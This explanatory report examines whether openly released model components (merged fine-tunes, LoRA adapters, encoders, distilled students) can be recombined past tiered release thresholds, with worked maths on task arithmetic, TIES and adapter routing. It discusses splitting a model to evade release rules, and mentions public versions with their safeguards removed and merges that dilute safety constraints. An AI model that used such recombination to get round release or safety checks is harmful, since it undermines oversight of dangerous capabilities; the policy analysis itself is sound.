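# Reassembling general AI capability from separately released model components

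## What is tiered release, and what does it mean to publish a model in parts?

Tiered release is a rule that lets developers publish some artificial intelligence models openly and restricts others, according to each model's capability, its generality or the computation used to train it. The simplest version keeps narrow models open and general models closed. A narrow model does one kind of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein. A general model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, does many kinds, including some that nobody trained it for. Supporters hope to keep most of the benefit of open publication while restricting the systems that could do the most harm.

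The rule's test applies to one model at a time, but developers also publish pieces of models, and other people routinely modify and combine what they download. A component is any separately published piece of a model, or a specialist model that can serve as a piece of something larger. Recombination means using any method to build one model or system from separately published components. If two components each pass the test but their combination would have failed it, the rule has allowed what it was meant to prevent.

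### The pieces of a model

Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its output for a given input. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains in a report on open models that the developer sets these values through training, by running the model through many examples, which for a large language model means trillions of fragments of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes.

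A base model is a broadly pretrained model that people adapt into specialised versions, mostly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Fine-tuning typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expects the gap to widen.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes what a fixed base model does. The most common kind, the low-rank adapter (LoRA), represents a change to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin grids. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-16 adapter for it stores about 131,000, or less than 1% as many.

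An encoder turns raw input, such as a photograph or a recording, into lists of numbers that another model can use. A connector is a small trained layer that converts those lists into a form a language model accepts. An expert module is a block of weights specialised in one domain. It sits beside other expert modules in a single model, and a router selects which modules process each piece of input.

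Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download and modify them, but it falls short of full open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can modify the model but could not rebuild it. A developer cannot take weights back after publishing them. NTIA illustrates this with Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI published through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

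The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Hedlin also says that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) use "component" more broadly in *Beyond Release*, to include a system's training data, code and documentation as well as its weights. They also distinguish availability from access, because people can't use a published component without the hardware and skill to run it. In their comparison, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight top-end graphics processors, worth about $200,000, even in compressed form. Small adapters and encoders can be much cheaper to run and to work on, which is part of why people trade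 them so freely.

### What the proposals measure

Few proposals draw the line exactly between narrow and general. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, comes close in a scheme meant to steer developers towards controllable "Tool AI". It asks whether a system is strong in each of three properties:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out tasks of many steps, or complex actions in the world, without much human oversight.
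- Generality is strong if it has a wide scope, performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence is strong if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks.

A system's risk tier, from 0 to 3, is the number of strong properties it has. DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold is better than any human at its task but neither general nor autonomous, so it falls in Tier 1. OpenAI's GPT-3 also falls in Tier 1, because it was very general but not very good. OpenAI's later o3 model is in Tier 2 because it counts as both general and intelligent. Tier 1 calls for safety audits before deployment, Tier 2 for registration and a numerical bound on the risk of major harm, and Tier 3 for formal proof that the system is controllable, including a kill switch that nobody can remove. A fourth tier prohibits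 any system that uses more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in training, or more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second in operation, until there is an international agreement to lift the cap. The scheme does not address open publication separately, but Tier 3 models would presumably stay closed, because it is hard to guarantee that nobody can remove a kill switch if anybody can edit the weights.

Özcan and colleagues instead propose a tiered approach based on tested risk. A developer would publish a model's weights only after showing, against specific threat scenarios, that publication is safe enough. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could restrict it to vetted researchers, as with medical databases such as the UK Biobank, or let people use it in a sandbox without access to its weights. Government AI safety institutes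 would develop the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues treat size as only a rough proxy for capability, though they note that some of the ten most downloaded text-generation models were about 400 times larger than others.

The paper *Position* (2025) urges governments to require every laboratory that releases a frontier model to also publish a small "analog" of it. The laboratory would make the analog by distillation, which means training a small student model to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher model. It could keep the larger model private.

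Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would place obligations on developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company expects that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a capability threshold may then make more sense. In a July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

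These measures can give different results for the same model. A small analog of a chatbot would pass a test of size but fail a strict test of generality. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow, the reverse of what one would expect from a crude capability test. Narrow tools can also carry risks. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological misuse, one by the US National Academies on specialised design tools such as protein-engineering software, and one by the RAND Corporation mainly on large language models. They find that the two reports convey very different levels of urgency. A release rule applied to one component at a time divides the subject in much the same way.

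So far these are proposals. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers alone decide whether to publish a model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, tested the result, and concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available. This is stricter than testing only the published version, because it accounts for what others will do to the model, but it still tests only one model. In the United States, the government's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). China's government says it is committed to both openness and control, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads its official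 statements as showing that it has not settled how to balance the two.

### The problem, stated exactly

Write *c*(M) for the score of a model M on whatever the rule measures, and T for the threshold. The rule allows open publication when *c*(M) is below T. Components A and B defeat the rule if

*c*(A) < T and *c*(B) < T, but *c*(A ⊕ B) > T,

where A ⊕ B stands for the best system that someone can build from the two with modest further effort. The limit on effort matters. With unlimited data and computing power a person could train almost anything past the threshold, and the components would then have contributed nothing worth regulating. The definition extends to any number of components, and one of them may be a base model that has been public for years.

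Suppose a test covers ten subjects, and the rule keeps closed any model that averages above 60%. Model A scores 90% in five subjects and 20% in the rest, and model B does the opposite. Each averages 55% and passes. A system that only sent each question to whichever model is stronger in that subject would average 90%, using answers that A or B could already give alone.

That arithmetic holds only if both sets of skills survive the joining, and often they do not. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) reports a test on separately released models that shared one base, Qwen3.5-4B. Averaging the weight changes of two, three and five releases gave accuracy 1.9, 3.1 and 4.7 points lower, across 36 benchmarks, than using one of the releases on its own. The test used plain averaging with no further training, so it is little evidence about other methods, but it shows that a combination does not always beat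 its parts.

There are four main routes from A and B to A ⊕ B:

- Merging combines the weights of several models into one set of weights, with little or no further training.
- Adding modules attaches adapters or expert modules to a shared model, sometimes with a router to choose among them.
- Joining an encoder to a language model through a connector gives the language model a new kind of input, such as images.
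- Distilling trains one student on the outputs of several teachers, so the student acquires skills without containing any of the teachers' weights.

How the parts are combined affects what a rule can detect. Averaging two models of the same shape produces a model no larger than either, so a limit on parameter count would not detect the merger, but placing expert modules side by side increases the count. Two models trained with 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each are under the Future of Life Institute's compute cap, but together they exceed it if the rule adds their training compute, which existing laws may or may not do. A capability test would catch any combination that someone tested, but nobody can test a combination before its parts exist.

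The Institute's three-property count also has a gap. A component strong only in generality and another strong only in intelligence each belong in Tier 1, but a system that combined them and kept both strengths would belong in Tier 2. AlphaFold attached to GPT-3 would probably not qualify, because the definition requires a general system to match experts across a broad range of tasks, and this one would do so only in protein folding. Qualifying would take many specialist models or a better general model.

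### Who does the combining

Recombination can come about in three ways, which leave different people knowing about it and able to prevent it.

In the first case, one developer splits a model on purpose. The developer has the complete system, or a design for it, makes the parts to fit together, and releases them separately so that each stays below the threshold. A regulator could in principle ask what the whole system can do, since the developer is in a position to know. However, publishing in parts does not prove evasion. Anthropic mentions modular training, in work with the company AE Studio, as a promising way to make open weights safer.

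In the second case, unconnected publishers release parts that happen to fit. Two teams might fine-tune the same public base model, one for chemistry and one for programming, without having heard of each other. The two resulting models are candidates for merging because they share a base. The models in *One Offset, Many Models* were related in this way too. The first team to publish could not have tested the combination, because the second team's model did not exist yet.

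In the third case, a third party assembles parts that nobody meant to be joined. The assembler makes them fit by training a connector or a router, or uses several models as teachers for a new one. The original publishers may never learn of it. In the open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in defence of open weights, the signatories accept that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) adds that merging after release can obscure provenance, meaning the record of which earlier models a model came from, and can dilute safety constraints. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, argues against testing altogether because people combine and alter an open model so quickly that a federal test of the original could be out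 of date within days. That is a fair objection to relying on a single test at release, but a weaker argument for having no test, since the original still determines much of what later builders have to work with.

Third parties often alter released models. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Petropoulos and colleagues count thousands of versions from which users have deliberately removed the safeguards. But there appears to be no publicly documented case of a developer splitting a model to get round an AI release rule. This is weak evidence about what developers would do under a strict rule, because they have no reason to split a model they are allowed to publish whole.

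## When can separately fine-tuned models be merged by adding their weights?

Merging takes the least compute of the four routes because it only requires arithmetic on files of weights, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. It mostly works when the originals are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Averaging models that started from different bases usually produces a model that doesn't work, even if each original was good at the same task.

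### Why averaging weights can work

A model's loss measures how wrong its outputs are on a set of data, and training is a search for weights that make the loss low. Each possible setting of the weights can be pictured as a point on a landscape whose height is the loss. In 2018 two groups, Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues, found that curved paths of low loss connect independently trained networks, so the networks do not sit in separate valleys with high ground between them. This property is known as mode connectivity.

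A curved path is no help in averaging two models, because the average lies on the straight line between them. Frankle and colleagues took up the straight line in 2020, and found that it can stay low when the two networks share part of their training history. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, survey this work and define the height of the ground in between, the loss barrier, as

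ΔL = max<sub>0≤α≤1</sub> L((1 − α)θ<sub>1</sub> + αθ<sub>2</sub>) − max(L(θ<sub>1</sub>), L(θ<sub>2</sub>)),

where θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> are the two sets of weights, L is the loss, and α is the position along the line from the first to the second. If ΔL is close to zero, any blend of the two models is about as good as the worse of them, or better. For an even average there is also a limit on the damage:

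L(average) − ½(L(θ<sub>1</sub>) + L(θ<sub>2</sub>)) ≤ (S/8) ‖θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>2</sub>‖²,

where S is a constant for how sharply the slope of the loss can change. The worst case grows with the square of the distance between the models. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, so two fine-tuned versions of one base lie close together. Models trained from scratch lie far apart, and for them the limit is too loose to guarantee anything useful.

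Models from different bases are also hard to merge because their neurons can be in different orders. Suppose one network has two neurons with incoming weights 4 and −2, and a second network has the same two neurons in the opposite order, −2 and 4. If the outgoing connections are also swapped, both networks compute the same function. But averaging their weights gives both neurons an incoming weight of 1, which neither network had. A network with *d* hidden layers of *n* neurons has (*n*!)<sup>*d*</sup> such orderings, and nothing makes two independent training runs arrive at the same one.

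The remedy is to match each neuron in one network to the neuron in the other that does the most similar job, reorder one network accordingly, and then average the weights. Song and Zheng note that merging can fail even after this alignment because the networks' internal signals differ in typical strength, which requires another correction. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model avoid these problems because their neurons keep the positions they had in the base.

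Models that share a design can't always be merged by adding their weights. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports merging experiments on an encoder that makes decisions rather than writing text. When the experimenters added one specialist's weight changes to a plain model trained with a different random seed, the average result over eight cases failed the test they had set in advance.

### Adding, trimming and choosing signs

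Ilharco and colleagues turned weight averaging into a simple algebra in 2023, under the name task arithmetic. If W<sub>0</sub> is the base model and W<sub>i</sub> a fine-tuned version of it, the task vector is the difference between them, and a merged model is the base plus a scaled sum of task vectors:

τ<sub>i</sub> = W<sub>i</sub> − W<sub>0</sub>, W<sub>merged</sub> = W<sub>0</sub> + λ Σ τ<sub>i</sub>.

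The number λ sets how far the weights move from the base model. Subtracting a task vector can weaken a skill. A low-rank adapter is already stored as a change to the base model's weights, so it can be added in the same way.

Take a base model with only four weights and two fine-tuned versions of it, one for maths and one for code.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
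| Base model | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Maths task vector | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Code task vector | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Plain merge, λ = ½ | 1.3 | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.4 |
| Maths vector after TIES | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Code vector after TIES | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.3 |
| TIES merge | 1.3 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.35 |

The two updates partly cancel on weight 2. Maths training raised it by 0.3 and code training lowered it by 0.5, so the sum is −0.2, which is less than half of the code change and in the wrong direction for maths. On weight 1 the updates have the same sign, so with λ = 1 the merged weight would be 1.6, further from its starting value than in either fine-tuned model. This is one reason to choose a smaller λ. With two models and λ = ½, the merge is exactly their average.

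TIES, which Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, tries to reduce the cancelling. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, describe it in three steps:

1. Trim. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector and set the others to zero. Keeping three out of four removes the maths change to weight 4 and the code change to weight 3.
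2. Choose signs. For each weight, find the direction with more total movement behind it, and set any change in the other direction to zero. On weight 2 the −0.5 outweighs the +0.3, so the maths change goes.
3. Merge what agrees. Add the remaining changes, divide by the number of models, scale by λ (here 1) and add the result to the base.

Weight 2 now moves halfway to its value in the code model, whereas the plain average moved it only a fifth of the way. But TIES resolves the conflict by discarding the maths model's change to that weight, so the merged model loses part of the maths skill if the skill depended on that change.

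DARE (Yu et al., 2024) sets a random fraction of each task vector's entries to zero and scales up the rest so that each change stays the same on average. If it drops half the entries, a change of +0.4 becomes either 0 or +0.8. Task vectors with fewer non-zero entries are less likely to change the same weights. People commonly run DARE before TIES.

### Merging whatever is available

Most tests of these methods use models fine-tuned for clearly separate tasks. Models downloaded from the internet make a messier collection, and Hitit and colleagues tested merging on collections of this kind. For each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen3, they collected 12 public fine-tuned versions. The set for the smallest Llama included a maths model, a smart-home assistant, an evaluator of offers on the television show *Shark Tank*, and a version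 with its refusals removed. They merged random subsets with six methods and scored the results on 16 standard benchmarks.

Only plain task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model. Its merges of two models beat the base 49% of the time, merges of four did so 88% of the time, and merges of six or more always did. The gains were generally under 1%, averaged over all the benchmarks. TIES also beat the base in most cases, but by only 0.1% to 0.2% on average. Two newer methods, which break each update into its main directions and then realign or rescale them, got worse as the number of models grew. One of them, Iso-C, scored about 5% below the base when it merged all twelve.

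Task arithmetic probably worked best because it was among the methods that changed the base model least, so its success is weak evidence for merging. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their own base model across the 16 benchmarks, so most had lost some general ability. Hitit and colleagues describe their version of task arithmetic as effectively an average, which stays close to the base. Iso-C moved the weights several times further.

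The same paper reports that merges usually beat the best single fine-tune for three of the four base models. That comparison is hard to use, because the table also shows 75% of the individual Qwen3 4B fine-tunes beating the best one, which is impossible. For the larger Llama, no merge of four or more models matched its one unusually strong fine-tune.

This is reassuring about random merging as a way to raise general ability, and it agrees with the losses in *One Offset, Many Models*. It is weaker evidence about someone deliberately choosing models for particular skills, who would not care about an average over 16 benchmarks. When Hitit and colleagues merged maths and medicine models that nobody had trained to be merged, the joint model did nearly as well in each field as a merge made for that field alone.

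### Training models so that they merge

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, argue that how developers train specialist models matters more than the formula for combining them. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on maths alone and, separately, on code alone, then merged the two resulting models in different proportions. As the code specialist's share rose, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, fell from about 85% to below 50%. No blend matched both specialists. When they instead trained one model on 70% maths and 30% code and the other on the reverse, the two merged well across a wide range of proportions.

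Part of that fall has little to do with merging. The code specialist alone scored only about 54% on MATH-500, so any blend made mostly of it would be poor at maths. When Kim and colleagues instead searched for the best proportions in a three-way merge of narrow maths, code and instruction-following specialists, the merged model scored 83.1% on MATH-500, against 84.4% for the maths specialist. Their own method scored slightly lower on that test, at 82.4%, but had a higher average across all five tests. These results suggest that narrow specialists merge tolerably at only a few proportions, which the assembler has to find by testing.

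Behaviours were harder to combine than subjects. When a model trained to give short answers was merged with one trained to reason at length, the result no longer switched between the two as the prompt required. Its responses were all long or all short, depending on which model had the larger share of the merge. Branches trained on both kinds of data could still switch.

In each round of the full method, the developer trains the branches, tests many blends, takes the best one as the new starting point, and uses the test results to adjust the data for the next round. The whole process took 70% to 75% of the training budget of the ordinary specialists. But it requires control over every branch from the beginning, so it can be used by a single developer who plans to split a model but not by a stranger who downloads finished specialists.

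So planned components should combine better than components found by chance. This makes a release rule somewhat more workable, because a regulator could ask the developer who planned the parts about the combined system. However, several findings narrow the gap between planned and unplanned components.

Unconnected publishers could follow a common recipe. Kim and colleagues took the data mixtures and proportions they had found for the Qwen3 model and reused them on a much smaller one, without a new search. The result averaged 37.5 on three tests, compared with 34.1 for an equal-weight merge of specialists. Scores rose on code and instruction following but fell on maths.

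An assembler can also make models more compatible after training. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (2026) reports merging a maths expert and a code expert, which were trained separately from the same base model by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful outputs). Directly averaging the two updates did damage. Filtering one expert's update first, to keep the part that fitted the structure of the base model's weights, produced merged models that beat the best single expert on the main maths and code averages, at both 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. This counts against Kim and colleagues' view that training determines whether models can be merged.

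Reinforcement learning itself seems to make models easier to merge. In *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), models tuned on example answers lost 22% of their performance when merged by plain averaging, while models tuned by reinforcement learning lost 17%. With TIES, the losses were 19% and 7.1%. If this holds generally, models that people find by chance should merge better as more publishers use reinforcement learning.

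Such merges may be limited in what they can add. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compared three ways of combining gains from reinforcement learning in several fields into one model. One merged specialist models, and another trained a single model on all the fields together, without specialists. All three made the model more likely to answer correctly at the first attempt, by favouring solutions that the base model could already produce, but none measurably widened the range of problems it could solve at all.

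### How much specialist skill survives in practice

Commercial developers now routinely merge specialist models. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, did this for a model with 111 billion parameters. Cohere first trained a general instruction-following model, then trained six specialists from it, for code, safety, maths, multilingual tasks, answering from retrieved documents, and general work on long texts. It merged the six, trained six new specialists from the result using preference and reinforcement learning methods, and merged those too.

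Cohere's merged model scored on average 1.8% below the specialists. Most measures stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist's score, and code performance dropped the most. Cohere used a weighted average, adjusted the weighting by hand, and found no significant benefit from more complicated methods, including task vectors.

Much of the effort went into keeping the specialists compatible. Adding one specialist sometimes damaged the skills of another, and even small differences in style or formatting between their shared training data could cause this. Cohere gave each specialist a little data from the other fields, which is close to the remedy that Kim and colleagues later proposed. A short, gentle round of fine-tuning after the merge brought scores on many measures up to the specialists' level or beyond it. Cohere tracked about 500 measures, and evaluating each candidate merge took far more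 computing power than making it. An outside assembler would also need to test each candidate this way, though with fewer skills to check.

The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did something similar at a larger scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that merging five specialists into a model with 375 billion parameters took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains. The team then fine-tuned the merged model for 8.6 days to close the remaining gaps, so merging accounts for only part of the finished model's performance.

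These retention figures can mislead because the model a specialist started from could already achieve most of the specialist's score. *AMARIS* (2026) gives a method for merging a specialist back into its general base, and reports that the merged model kept 94.8% of the specialist's score on a test of Southeast Asian languages. A better measure is how much of the specialist's improvement over its starting model survived the merge. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate this for a 32-billion-parameter model that the Russian company T-Tech merged from three specialists and that now handles 116 million requests a month.

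| Test | Shared starting model | Specialist | Merged model | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions, English | 68.59 | 72.25 | 72.27 | all |
| Calling software functions, Russian | 58.18 | 66.73 | 65.96 | 91% |
| The company's own requests | 66.00 | 70.73 | 69.57 | 75% |
| Difficult chat, Russian | 92.45 | 95.26 | 93.87 | 51% |
| Following instructions, Russian | 0.787 | 0.827 | 0.799 | 30% |

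On instruction following, the merged model kept 97% of the specialist's score but less than a third of its gain. The order of merging also mattered, because T-Tech used a method that blends two models at a time along an arc. One of the other orders Tsymboi and colleagues tried averaged 65.05 on T-Tech's own requests, below the shared starting model. They still preferred merging to training one model on all three goals at once, which needed 1.7 times the budget to match the merged model.

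Merging more specialists also shrinks the gains. In the *Altair-Nidhogg* experiments, averages of two specialists kept 75% of their gains, and the average of all four kept 52%.

Whether a merge crosses a release threshold depends on how much of each model's gain it keeps. In the earlier ten-subject example, the threshold was 60% and two models each scored 90% in half the subjects. Suppose both came from a public base that scored 20% in every subject. A merge that kept 75% of each gain would score 72.5% in every subject and break the rule, while one that kept 52% would score about 56% and pass. A merge reaches the threshold when it keeps about 57% of each gain, and T-Tech's five results, all from one carefully planned merge, fall on both sides of that figure.

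## Can stacks of small adapters make a broad model?

Specialist models often circulate as adapters rather than full sets of weights. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of low-rank adapters on Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands. An adapter usually serves a narrow purpose, so a release rule that judged each one alone would probably allow nearly all of them, even if loading many onto one base model produced a broad model.

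### What an adapter contains

A layer of a language model multiplies its input x by a large grid of weights, W. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in W. The method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced freezes W, trains two thin grids called A and B, and adds their product:

ΔW = BA, so the layer's output becomes Wx + BAx.

A reduces the input to r numbers, where r is the rank, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. At rank 16, the adapter can respond to only 16 features of each layer's input. If W has n<sub>out</sub> rows and n<sub>in</sub> columns, the adapter stores r(n<sub>in</sub> + n<sub>out</sub>) weights for W. In the earlier example of a 4,096 by 4,096 grid at rank 16, that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the number in W.

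A complete adapter has one such pair of thin grids for every large grid it modifies.

The size of a published file is therefore a poor basis for a threshold. Anyone can multiply B by A and add the result to W, which turns a small adapter file into a full-size model that behaves identically. The publisher can thus choose which size to release. A limit on the size of each file would also allow any number of small adapters. In *LoRA on the Go* (2025), 260 adapters for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B took up 6.8 gigabytes in total, about 22% of the base model's size, with each adapter averaging less than 0.1%.

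### How much one adapter can add

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the trained part of an adapter to 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Each number sets the strength of a fixed, partly random pattern of changes to the model's weights. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reportedly rose from 76% to 91% on that test. The size of the gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the model's score before this training as 88.2%. The model's average score on six maths tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained numbers, to 53.2 with 196, and to 55.2 with all 7.6 billion weights trained.

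Since 26 bytes can't hold much mathematics, Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Several of their results fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Training on example answers worked much worse than reinforcement learning at this size. They tested only maths, so the finding may not carry over to other subjects.

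Reasoning adapters are also cheap to make. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites one that substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9.

New facts take up more room in an adapter. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters to memorise a fictional phone book. At any given rank, recall dropped once the book grew too long, though higher-rank adapters could hold more. Splitting a long book among several small adapters kept accuracy high where one large adapter with the same total number of weights ran out of capacity, but only because the researchers always activated the right adapter. In a more realistic test, they trained one adapter on each of 15 research papers and used text similarity to match questions to adapters. Wrong matches hurt performance so much that the stack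 could do worse than a single adapter trained on all 15 papers.

### Ways to use several adapters at once

The exact way to sum two adapters is to add their products, each with its own coefficient:

ΔW = α<sub>1</sub>B<sub>1</sub>A<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>B<sub>2</sub>A<sub>2</sub>.

Software can store this sum as one adapter by concatenation, which means placing the two B grids side by side and stacking the two A grids. The rank of the new adapter is the sum of the old ranks. A more compact method adds the thin grids first and multiplies afterwards:

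ΔW = (α<sub>1</sub>B<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>B<sub>2</sub>)(α<sub>1</sub>A<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>A<sub>2</sub>).

The rank stays the same, but multiplying out the brackets produces two extra terms, B<sub>1</sub>A<sub>2</sub> and B<sub>2</sub>A<sub>1</sub>, which pair half of one adapter with a half of the other that it wasn't trained to work with. The multiplication also squares the coefficients, so with both set to ½, each adapter enters at a quarter of its trained strength. *Mostly Reading* (2026) reports making this mistake with 32 adapters, each of which entered at 1/1,024 of its strength instead of 1/32. PEFT, a widely used adapter library, avoids the squaring by taking square roots of the coefficients, but its linear method still produces the extra terms.

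The user can also learn the coefficients from examples, or use a router to select different adapters for each input. All four methods require adapters made for the same base model, but differ in what else the user must supply.

| Method | What the user needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the thin grids | Adapters of equal rank and a coefficient for each | Extra terms that nobody trained |
| Concatenating | Adapters of any rank and a coefficient for each | A larger combined adapter |
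| Learning the coefficients | A few solved examples of the new task | A new search for every task |
| Choosing for each input | A router, often built from sample questions | Many adapters kept ready for use |

*LoraHub* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known method for learning coefficients. Its experiments used 20 adapters drawn at random from a collection covering nearly 200 tasks, all made for the small language model FLAN-T5-large. For each new task, a search procedure tried different coefficients and kept those that worked best on five solved examples. The search took less than a minute on one graphics processor and did not compute gradients, which training usually requires.

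On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult tasks, LoraHub raised the average score from 27.0 to 34.7. Putting the five examples in the prompt instead gave 37.3, and training a new adapter on them gave 37.7. Much of LoraHub's gain may come from learning the answer format. Three tasks account for about 70% of the gain, and the unmodified model scored 0%, 0% and 6.7% on them, well below what guessing should achieve on multiple-choice questions.

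Choosing adapters for each input works better. Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, first found the best adapter for each of 48 known tasks, using up to 200 solved examples per task. For a new question, their system finds the most similar known tasks and blends the outputs of those tasks' adapters. When they removed the adapter for the task under test, a blend of three others reached 88.4% of that adapter's score on Llama 2 7B. With 1,567 adapters downloaded from Hugging Face in place of the 48, the figure was 85.7%. Both percentages include what the base model could already do without adapters.

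*Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining ten adapters, each covering a cluster of related tasks, on 256 language tasks. Routing did better than merging the adapters or averaging the predictions of all ten. It also beat a single adapter trained on all 256 tasks, which is good evidence that a stack can be broad. It did worse than a system that was told which task each question came from.

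### Do separately learned skills combine?

A stack can cover many tasks by using one adapter at a time. Solving a problem that needs two adapters together is harder, and the experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it works.

The most encouraging result comes from *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained two Llama-7B adapters, one on maths problems and the other on code. They concatenated the adapters and used a small sample of both training sets to learn separate coefficients for each layer. They tested the adapters on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkwardly large numbers. For each problem, the model had to write a short program, which a computer then ran.

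| Model | GSM-Hard problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.9% |
| With code adapter | 8.0% |
| With maths adapter | 14.2% |
| One adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8% |
| With both adapters, concatenated | 21.1% |

The code adapter added about 2 points and the maths adapter about 8. Even if the two had solved no new problems in common, together they would have solved only about 16%. The concatenated pair therefore solved some problems that neither adapter could solve alone, assuming neither had lost problems the base model could already solve. The advantage over pooled training may not last with more adapters. When Prabhakar and colleagues combined three adapters, each trained on a different prompt format, every merging method did worse than one adapter trained on all the data.

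Facts combine much less well than these skills did. In *Position: Pause Recycling LoRAs* (2025), Chen, Hoang and colleagues trained one adapter on who was married to whom and another on where each spouse lived. They then asked where a person's spouse lived, which requires one fact from each adapter. Accuracy stayed below 10% with models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, even when they prompted the models to reason step by step.

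Their mathematical analysis of a simplified one-layer model suggests why. Each adapter learns to change the output for the kind of question it was trained on. A two-step question partly resembles the training questions of both adapters, so the model mixes their two answers instead of using the first answer to look up the second.

Part of the difficulty also occurs in single models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that a model fine-tuned on separate facts failed to combine them when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. But Chen and colleagues note that a fully fine-tuned model can combine such facts when it writes out the steps, whereas their adapters failed even then. An assembler could probably get around this by asking the two parts of the question in turn, with a different adapter active for each, provided a person or program knew how to split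 it.

Planning the adapters together also solved most of the problem. Chen and colleagues added worked two-step examples about fictional people to both adapters' training data, and accuracy on the real names rose to between 74% and 95%. When they added the examples to only one adapter's data, accuracy was at most 35%. The examples did not have to involve the same relationships. With other relationships, such as where somebody studied, accuracy was 43% on the smallest model and 82% to 92% on the rest. Planning therefore helps with adapters as it does with merging, though unconnected publishers might get the same result by accident if they all included similar worked examples.

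### Adapters made by strangers

Liu and colleagues collected 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and tested whether combining them could improve the model on 62 tasks, with 100 solved examples of each. The base model averaged 46.7%. A plain average of 30 random adapters raised this only to 49.6%. Choosing 30 adapters by their scores on the examples, then tuning their coefficients on the same examples, raised it to 65.2%. But training one new adapter on those examples, without using any of the public adapters, gave 65.7%.

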